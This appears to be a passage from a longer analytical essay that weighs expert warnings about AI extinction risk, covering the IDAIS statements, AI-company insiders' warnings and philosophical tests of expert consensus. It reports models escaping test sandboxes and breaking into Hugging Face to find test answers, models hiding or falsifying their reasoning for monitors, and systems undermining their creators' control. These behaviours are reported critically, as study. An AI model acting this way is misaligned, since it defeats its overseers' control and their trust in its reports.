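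At Ditchley Park, the signatories had asked developers to satisfy regulators that their systems were safe. In Beijing, they had put "the onus" on developers to give convincing evidence of safety, such as rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In Venice, they proposed a procedure. Authorities would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, which the signatories described as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Outsiders would audit the safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards, because tests give only a "coarse-grained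 understanding" of a model.

The Venice proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, which must wait until it can show that its model is safe. The argument from missing evidence puts that burden on the regulator, who must let the company proceed unless there is proof that the model is dangerous. Because the effect of missing evidence depends on who bears the burden, the proposal is a serious reply to the claim that governments have to wait for peer-reviewed proof.

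Companies can object that the task would be impossible, since the signatories themselves conceded that nobody has yet developed the science needed to control advanced AI. If they are right, no honest developer could write a convincing safety case for a model far above the thresholds, and the procedure would in effect ban such models. Russell accepted this consequence in 2023, when he said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Safety cases also face the difficulty that Uuk and colleagues found in the experiments on loss of control. If responsible tests of whether a model would escape cannot be fully realistic, developers will find it hard to rule out an escape.

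Makers of drugs and aircraft meet safety standards that regulators and specialists have agreed on, without having to prove that their products pose no danger. Those standards draw on long records of trials and accidents, which do not exist for frontier AI. The Venice signatories acknowledged that they needed "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" to put their proposal into practice. They did not say where the thresholds should lie, which would determine how many models the rule affected.

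Even if the burden of proof shifts, somebody still has to justify treating AI like a new drug rather than a new word processor, and that justification currently relies partly on experiments and partly on expert judgment. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, also wants scientists to decide what evidence a developer should provide before deployment. Dong admits that expecting verification to take all the politics out of technology would be naive.

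### Deception and control in Shanghai

The fourth meeting, in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people and might escape their control. The resulting "Shanghai Consensus" stated that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies. It called for safety assurance from developers, red lines whose observance other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

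Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, reported that much of the consensus echoed earlier IDAIS statements. It identified the use of the present tense as new, since the earlier statements had mostly described the risks as future ones. Concordia AI's chief executive had signed the consensus, so the organisation had no reason to belittle it.

A sceptic can accept the examples and still question the word "propensity". A model that deceives its developers in a test designed to tempt it has shown that it can deceive, but not that it tends to do so in ordinary use. The "weakly plausible" grade from Uuk and colleagues does not refute the Shanghai signatories, but it is much more cautious than their wording. The signatories also inferred from deception in current systems that people could lose control of future ones, and they marked this as an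 inference by writing that the evidence was "suggesting" future systems "may" escape.

Others may doubt the hosts' political motives. A month before the meeting, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that motivation within China to address catastrophic risk might be limited. It thought the Chinese government supported a new national AI safety association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority was economic growth. On that view, a gathering of famous foreign scientists just before Shanghai's World AI Conference was good publicity for the hosts, whatever they meant to do about the risk.

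The list of signatories gives this suspicion some support. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 32 people for Shanghai. Eight of them held posts at one of the three host organisations, and two worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank. But publicity for Shanghai cannot explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Russell signed, since both had given similar warnings in the West for years. The political objection makes Chinese signatures weaker evidence of Chinese policy, but it has little bearing on whether the systems deceived their developers.

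### The London forecast

In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and focused on the risk of people using AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories did not mention extinction, existential risk or red lines, and named loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead. The organisers had set AI-enabled attacks as the theme, so the omission does not imply that the scientists had stopped worrying about extinction.

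The participants proposed a legal compact that would require testing any model with strong hacking abilities and, if necessary, delaying its release. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could fix weaknesses first. To prevent biological attacks, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data.

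The signatories also forecast that within a year, non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". Unlike claims about the coming decades, this forecast can be proved wrong soon enough to matter, because the year ends in April 2027.

The wording makes the forecast harder to test. The forecast is about access, so a year without a disastrous attack would not refute it. The signatories did not specify which capabilities "certain" refers to. The Chinese version translates "minimal capacity" as extremely limited resources, while Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) paraphrases it as minimal technical capacity. A rich criminal gang with no skilled hackers would have minimal technical capacity but not extremely limited resources. In English, "non-state actor" covers non-governmental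 groups and individuals, whereas the Chinese term covers those acting without a government's authorisation, which would exclude a private contractor that a government had hired to attack someone.

Part of what the London signatories described had already happened. On 7 April, ten days before they met, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could discover and exploit unknown software flaws, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026). On 15 April, two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise. The signatories went further, claiming that such abilities would soon reach people with very little skill or money.

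Reports from later in the year support the general direction. In July the Paris Peace Forum (2026) described AI-assisted hacking as an "industrial-scale capability" and wrote that criminals and state-affiliated groups were attempting to use AI models for entire attacks. However, these attempts did not necessarily succeed, and state-affiliated groups have more than minimal capacity.

In October, 420 scientists from more than thirty countries published an open letter after several advanced models had escaped their isolated environments and compromised outside infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026). Those incidents are strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence for the London forecast, which was about unskilled people using models to break into systems, not models doing so themselves. They are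 closer to the cyberattack red line from Beijing and to the loss of control that the London signatories had left for later.

As of December 2026, the forecast looks plausible but unconfirmed. The clearest confirmation would be an intrusion by people with no previous skill or backing, using methods that investigators had seen only from states. It would show that the signatories were right about hacking, where experts get quick and frequent feedback. That would be a reason to take their other warnings more seriously, but only weak evidence that their judgment is good on extinction, where there is no such feedback.

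### What agreement between rivals is worth

In negotiating these statements, scientists from countries that compete over AI agreed on particular dangers and remedies, which a list of names cannot show. Guest and colleagues hoped that publishing the results of such meetings would create common knowledge that experts in both the United States and China are concerned, so that neither side neglects precautions because it expects the other to neglect them. The statements serve that purpose well and also make it harder to dismiss the concern as a niche interest of a few people in California.

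Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can work across borders partly because they rely on evidence and are comfortable expressing uncertainty. It also warns that politics can influence scientific meetings and that policymakers can co-opt experts. The IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London express less uncertainty than one would hope. They give no probabilities and don't say where the participants disagreed. The Oxford signatories cited no studies, and the only footnote in the London text defines "non-state actors". The London signatories asserted that "controlled studies" show AI gives substantial help with virology protocols, but they did not name one. A specialist could probably find the studies, but a legislator's assistant might struggle. Sceptics who want sources will do better with the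 International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus, which went through review.

The English and Chinese versions of the statements sometimes differ in meaning. In the Ditchley Park statement, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English version but will pose one in the Chinese. In the London statement, the stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These may be translation errors made under time pressure, but one would expect people who had argued over every phrase to notice a tenfold difference in the number of lives at risk.

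Because the negotiations are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a statement expresses what all the participants believed or the most that reluctant participants would accept. The participants may think the danger is greater or smaller than they wrote. If a future meeting published a short note of the points its participants could not agree on, as courts publish dissenting opinions, readers could learn much more from the points they did agree on.

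The October letter is a rough check on whether the invited scientists' views differed from those of their colleagues. Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) put the number of signatories at around 400. They wanted an international body to set common standards for AI and record every failure of control or containment. The participants in Venice had proposed a body with similar duties two years earlier. The October signatories were also self-selected, and some may have attended the dialogues, but the proposal clearly appealed to far more scientists than the Safe AI Forum had ever invited.

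## Warnings from researchers inside AI companies

Many of the scientists at the dialogues work at universities and know the newest AI systems mainly from what companies choose to publish. Employees of those companies use models before anyone else and can read internal test results. They may therefore know things about the danger that no outside reviewer can look up, which makes their warnings valuable but hard to check.

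In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had a great deal of private information about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how serious the risks were, but only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. Confidentiality agreements kept employees from telling the public, and whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks. The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against critics, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let them go public until such a channel existed.

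The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" mentioned human extinction as a possible result of losing control of autonomous AI, but disclosed no internal findings that would help anyone judge how likely it was. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign openly.

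### The request to pace the frontier

Two years later, far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July with more than a thousand signatories. Its page soon listed 1,171, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

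The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

The signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer; and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A GitHub user called akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. It listed 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic supplied nearly half the signatures, although Google and Meta are much larger companies. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who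 have probably never watched a model try to break out of a test.

Citing the statement's 1,171 signatures as a vote on extinction misuses them, because the statement does not contain the word "extinction" and the signatories' comments vary considerably. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate "to survive". Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties of the free world. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary, a goal close to that of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

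Shortly before, a security breach at OpenAI had alarmed many people in the industry. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

### The September 2026 episode

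Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In posts on X that drew more than 100 million views, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said Anthropic believed it was the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

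Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his reply. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" and did not repeat the accusation of irresponsibility.

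Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

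Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of AI agents with similarly bad goals could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

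Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He based his argument on an incident that outsiders could investigate, so readers can judge the argument without relying on his authority, though they still have to trust him about the speed of progress inside Anthropic.

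At the end of September, Nanda and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in videos collected by Palisade Research, a safety non-profit. Nanda put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

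On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The sources said that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

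OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed what the sources had said about the tests. But readers cannot tell how many employees "many" refers to, or how many of the sources had seen the tests themselves.

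### What insiders are in a position to know

Coxon's most famous sentence is a claim about other people's beliefs, which he was well placed to make after three years among them. Marks, Hubinger and several others confirmed it from their own experience. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. These accounts are good evidence that the fear is common and sincere among researchers at these companies, including senior ones.

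The replies to Coxon's post don't show how common the fear of extinction is among researchers at AI companies. People who agreed with Coxon had an obvious reason to reply to a post that millions were reading, while a colleague who thought the fear exaggerated could stay silent to avoid a quarrel. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who also replied, said he did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction. The replies are also not independent of the July statement, because Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Wolfe and Nanda had all signed it.

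The warnings also differ in substance. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away at most, whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Christiano was mainly concerned about loss of control, which he expected to be permanent if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment. He wrote that "most people could die" as a result, a conditional claim about an outcome short of extinction. Nanda's estimate, as reported, had no date. It would be wrong to average these statements or treat them as the same forecast.

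Hubinger and Nanda each gave a lower bound of 10% without showing how they reached it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that, inside a laboratory, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If that is what they meant, there was probably no calculation for an outsider to check. The figure still shows that two people who work on the problem every day do not consider extinction a remote possibility.

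Insiders' access to secret models is of limited help in determining whether their warnings are right. Coxon told CNN that he was not scared by what current models could do but by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. An unreleased model may show how fast capabilities are growing, but not whether researchers will solve alignment in time or whether a system that escaped could actually kill everyone. Insiders' views on those questions are forecasts and need the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

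Their position makes these researchers hard to doubt when they say that alignment is unsolved. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he would know if it had one. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Both are statements about the present by senior people at rival companies, and both were embarrassing to their employers. They don't prove that superintelligence would be fatal, but they are strong evidence against the assumption that the companies have the problem under control.

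### Money, pressure and shared beliefs

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told Mills (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. He kept shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well. Giving up that much money is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. That may well be true, but he was not being asked to give up his equity.

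Colleagues who stayed had financial interests that could favor or discourage such warnings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Talk of extinction might attract investors by making the technology sound powerful, but it might also bring regulation and delays that would reduce the company's value. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is limited evidence that the company believes in those risks, because a company can be sued for leaving a danger out of its disclosures to investors and has little reason not to include it.

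Amodei's interests are easier to identify. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slowing it. A leading company can lose less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. That week, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Campaigners wrote in *OpenAI Report Card* that the timing made the appointment look like a PR move. That is more a reason to question OpenAI's motives than Christiano's, since he had worked on AI safety for a decade.

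Speaking out can also be risky, and the risk varies between companies. On the first day, 267 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, although some of the most senior people in the industry had signed openly. Employees who spoke to Palisade said that laboratories celebrated the people who built new models more than those who urged caution. At Anthropic, by contrast, an employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, and some may have found it more awkward to refuse. The company's large share of the signatures could reflect greater concern, greater freedom to speak or gentle pressure to conform, and the list does not show which.

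Hiring may strengthen shared beliefs. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that Anthropic has asked job candidates about money because Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. A company that tries to hire people who believe in its mission will probably end up with many who already thought AI was dangerous. Marks observed that senior staff are more worried. They may have seen more evidence, or they may have joined early because they were worried.

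People also move between the companies. Coxon came to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Nanda worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind. Similar fears at three companies are therefore partly the fears of one professional circle. The testimony of Coxon and Pachocki deserves some extra weight because their main work was on making models more capable, whereas researchers who specialise in safety, like Hubinger and Nanda, may have chosen their field because they were already afraid.

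A shared culture can also encourage complacency. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic, which could help staff justify pressing ahead. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety but worried about what competition would do to it later. That admission weakens his charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, but it makes him a more credible witness, since someone inventing a scandal would probably have left it out.

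### What the companies could publish

Companies could publish much of this private evidence without revealing anything dangerous. The simplest step would be an anonymous survey of technical staff, published with the exact questions and the response rate. It would show outsiders how many employees shared Coxon's fear and over what period, though it would measure only what employees believe.

Evidence about the models would be more useful than warnings. If a model has become difficult to contain, other researchers need to know how often it escaped, how many times the company ran the test, what safeguards were in place and whether the testers had encouraged it to escape. A company could release those details without disclosing the software flaws that the model exploited. It could also report how often a model gave false accounts of its reasoning, provided it explained how its researchers established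 what the model was really doing.

Coxon said that models know when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. Yet Uuk and colleagues found that the published evidence leaned against situational awareness, which includes this ability. Coxon may have been describing newer models than those they covered, or he may have meant something weaker than they did. Published rates of test recognition for each model, with the definition used, would help others find out which.

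AI companies cannot publish everything. Full records of a cyberattack might help criminals repeat it, and details of training methods are commercially valuable. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to address this. They would work inside the company, somewhat as supervisors do in some banks, and could report on its safety practices and how it trains its models, as well as on the finished products. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September, and Amodei's second essay proposed it as a principle for legislation. A law would matter because a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it if it dislikes the findings.

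Financial independence from AI companies is harder to arrange. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, depends on a $36 million grant from a funder that is waiting for AI companies to go public before it receives much more money, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That doesn't discredit Redwood's findings, but funding for the people who check AI companies should not depend on those companies' success.

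The breach is the best example so far of private evidence becoming public. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and reported it to law enforcement, before OpenAI had traced the activity to its own tests. Outsiders therefore don't have to take an employee's word that an unreleased model escaped and attacked a real company. They can't repeat the experiment, however, because OpenAI has since deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers.

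## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

Most legislators can't inspect an unreleased model or judge a paper on deceptive behaviour in language models, so they have to decide whom to believe. Philosophers were working on this problem long before AI became a concern, and the tests they have proposed apply both to experts who dismiss the risk of extinction and to those who sign warnings about it.

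### When an appeal to authority is a fallacy

Logic textbooks list the appeal to authority, or *ad verecundiam* ("to modesty"), as a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* traces the idea to John Locke, who in 1690 described how people win arguments by making it seem immodest to contradict someone eminent. Locke was probably thinking of social rank more than of expertise. Jeremy Bentham complained in 1824 that politicians use authority "in the place of such relevant arguments as might have been brought forward". His complaint applies to a campaigner who, when asked for evidence, lists names instead of citing the available experiments and arguments.

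According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an appeal to authority is fallacious if the person cited is not an authority on the subject, and it is a mistake to rely on only some of the authorities when they disagree. People on both sides of the AI debate make the second mistake, some by quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio without Yann LeCun, others by quoting only LeCun. But disagreement among experts is no reason to assume that AI is safe, just as it would be foolish to drive a bus over a bridge when engineers disagree about whether it will hold.

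Outside these cases, it is often reasonable to believe experts. The logician Douglas Walton treats the argument from expert opinion as defeasible, meaning it stands until someone gives a good reason to withdraw it. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) lists six questions a layperson should ask. How credible is the expert? Does the expert's field include the claim? What exactly did the expert say? Is the expert personally trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Is the opinion based on evidence? If a question goes unanswered, the argument lapses until someone answers it.

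At least the best-known signatories of the extinction statement are credible experts. The statement is weaker support when people cite it for more than the signatories signed, such as the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. It also cites no evidence, so anyone who wants to answer the sixth question must look in the signatories' other writings.

Some philosophers think expert opinion is weak support even when it passes such tests. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate. Walton had replied to an earlier version of this argument that it covers only the simplest form of the appeal ("an expert says so, therefore it is so") and leaves out the further questions. His reply is fair for a doctor's diagnosis but less convincing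 for extinction, where the uncertainty is extreme and nobody can fully answer the question about evidence. Mizrahi's objection applies equally to experts who are confident that AI is safe.

### Goldman's five tests

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who lacks the time or ability to become an expert can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman suggests looking at the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties rate them (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and how often they have been right in the past.

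A novice usually cannot check the technical premises of an argument, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, which is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quickness and polish can mislead, since a well-coached witness has both. Comparing experts this way requires an exchange of arguments, so a reader cannot do it with a one-sentence statement. The long public disagreement between LeCun and his two fellow prizewinners is far more useful.

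Interests are easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. In the AI debate, both sides have financial interests, because some signatories run AI companies and some opponents of regulation invest in them. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect. Researchers in a specialty may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders because they compete with other specialties for money and recognition. People who study AI catastrophe depend on funders who take it seriously, so outsiders have reason to watch for this, though the far more numerous people who build AI for a living have the opposite incentive.

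Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Most people today could not tell whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others do not. If people are still here in 2036, they can mark down anyone who was certain they would not be, but nobody would be left to credit an expert who correctly predicted extinction. The nearest substitute for such a track record is an expert's record on shorter-term questions about AI.

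*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) presents the more pessimistic view that outsiders who try to judge between experts are unlikely to reliably form better-justified beliefs. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes choose well, but often lack the information to do so.

Goldman notes in a footnote that peer review "introduces the opinions of other experts". Someone who asks for peer-reviewed proof is therefore also relying on expert judgment, that of two or three specialists who have read the whole argument. The extinction statement offers the judgment of several hundred people on a sentence. The two differ in how much the experts examined before giving their opinion.

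### What a count of names can show

People who cite the extinction statement rely mainly on Goldman's second test, agreement among experts. A simple example with invented numbers shows how little we may learn from a count of signatures.

Suppose there are 20,000 AI researchers, of whom 10 percent would sign a warning if the risk of extinction were small and 40 percent would sign if it were large. An organiser who asked everyone would collect about 2,000 names in the first case and 8,000 in the second, so readers could infer from the total whether the risk was small or large. But if the organiser stopped at 350 names and published, the letter would look the same in both cases, because more than enough researchers would be willing to sign.

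Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here both probabilities are practically 1, so the ratio is too, and the letter should not change a reader's opinion of the risk.

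Ten researchers picked at random would be more informative than those 350, because we would know how many people could have said no. If four of the ten were willing to sign, the likelihood ratio would be (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) ÷ (0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶), or about 22 to 1 in favour of the large risk. Readers of the extinction statement don't know how many people could have declined to sign it, so they are close to the position in the example.

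The invented percentages also favor treating the letter as evidence, because they assume that researchers become more willing to sign as the true danger grows. If their willingness depended mostly on temperament or on what their friends were doing, even a complete count would provide little evidence about the risk.

The 350 names in the example do show that at least 1.75 percent of researchers were willing to sign, assuming all the signatories were researchers, which was not true of the real list. The real list also refutes the claim that no serious expert is worried, since Hinton and Bengio signed it and have both given their reasons at length elsewhere. A few such names are enough to refute the claim, and several hundred make it harder to dismiss those few as eccentrics.

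Readers can learn more from the list by taking a small group and counting who signed and who did not. Of the three neural-network prizewinners, Hinton and Bengio signed and LeCun did not. With the same invented percentages, that would favour the large risk by about 11 to 1 if the three had decided independently. They probably did not, because they are old colleagues. Nobody chose this group before seeing who had signed, so a sceptic could pick a less favourable one.

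### When experts influence one another

Goldman illustrates the problem of dependence with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's credibility. To see why, call the disputed claim H and the two experts X and Y. Learning that both believe H gives this likelihood ratio:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) × P(Y agrees with X, if H is true)] ÷ [P(X believes H, if H is false) × P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

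Suppose expert X gives an opinion on a hypothesis H, and expert Y agrees. Y's opinion counts as extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with probability 1 whether H is true or false. The two probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving only X's opinion as evidence. They also cancel if Y agrees with X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that figure is the same whether H is true or false.

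Experts can meet that condition in two ways. Y may have separate evidence, such as a different experiment, or Y may check X's reasons for mistakes and agree only after finding none. So a researcher who came to fear AI after reading Bengio's essays can add weight to Bengio's view if they would have noticed a bad argument. An employee's signature adds no weight if they signed because the chief executive had.

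The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices without evidence to the contrary could assume experts are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few colleagues.

A formula from statistics shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of numbers. Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the average correlation between any two experts' errors is r. The variance of their average estimate is then (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For m fully independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to whom the group is equivalent:

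m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the opinions of 350 experts have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about five independent opinions, or 350 ÷ (1 + 349 × 0.2). Recruiting more people from the same circle would hardly help, because the number of equivalent independent opinions can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here. The 350 opinions would be worth about 19 independent ones at a correlation of 0.05, and about two at 0.5.

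The 0.2 is an invented figure, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI researchers. The formula is also meant for numerical estimates rather than signatures, so it gives only a rough guide to how a letter should be weighed. But AI researchers read the same papers, and many have worked for the same few companies. Five people from a different background, whose errors were independent of everyone else's, would provide as much evidence as the whole list of 350. That is one reason to value the agreement of Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, although the organisers chose the participants and some of them have known each other for years.

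Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they repeat one another's arguments, but even five independent opinions are worth having. Patients agree to major surgery based on two. The same caution applies to agreement among sceptics, many of whom also repeat one another.

### Miller's conditions for a consensus based on knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that Goldman requires too much independence among experts. Scientists who argue with each other and divide up the work become dependent on one another, Miller points out, yet their joint conclusion usually deserves more trust than the opinions of people working alone. The criticism is somewhat unfair, since Goldman gives credit to an expert who critically examines a colleague's reasons. But it leads Miller to a better way to judge a consensus statement, which is to ask what best explains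 the experts' agreement.

Experts may agree because they know something, but they may also have been lucky, share a bias, or have misleading evidence. Or they may have decided that agreeing would be useful. In 1956, leading geneticists drafted a report on the effects of atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences and concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they did not think the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

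Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions, each a matter of degree, are all met.

The first condition, which Miller calls social calibration, is that the experts mean the same thing by their words and share standards of evidence. The consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo arguably failed this test, because each delegation could interpret terms like "family planning" and "reproductive rights" in its own way. Signatories can also interpret "the risk of extinction from AI" differently. David Krueger, who proposed the statement, and Bruce Schneier, who later said he did not believe in the risk, had not agreed on anything substantial. The red lines from Beijing meet this condition better, despite vague words such as "unduly".

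The second condition is that varied evidence all seems to support the conclusion, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. The case for AI risk draws on different kinds of evidence, including conceptual arguments, laboratory tests and now some real incidents. But Uuk and colleagues found that the published experiments do not all support the same conclusion.

The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study, and then supposes that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence looks the same, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. The extinction statement meets this condition better than the other two because its signatories are varied.

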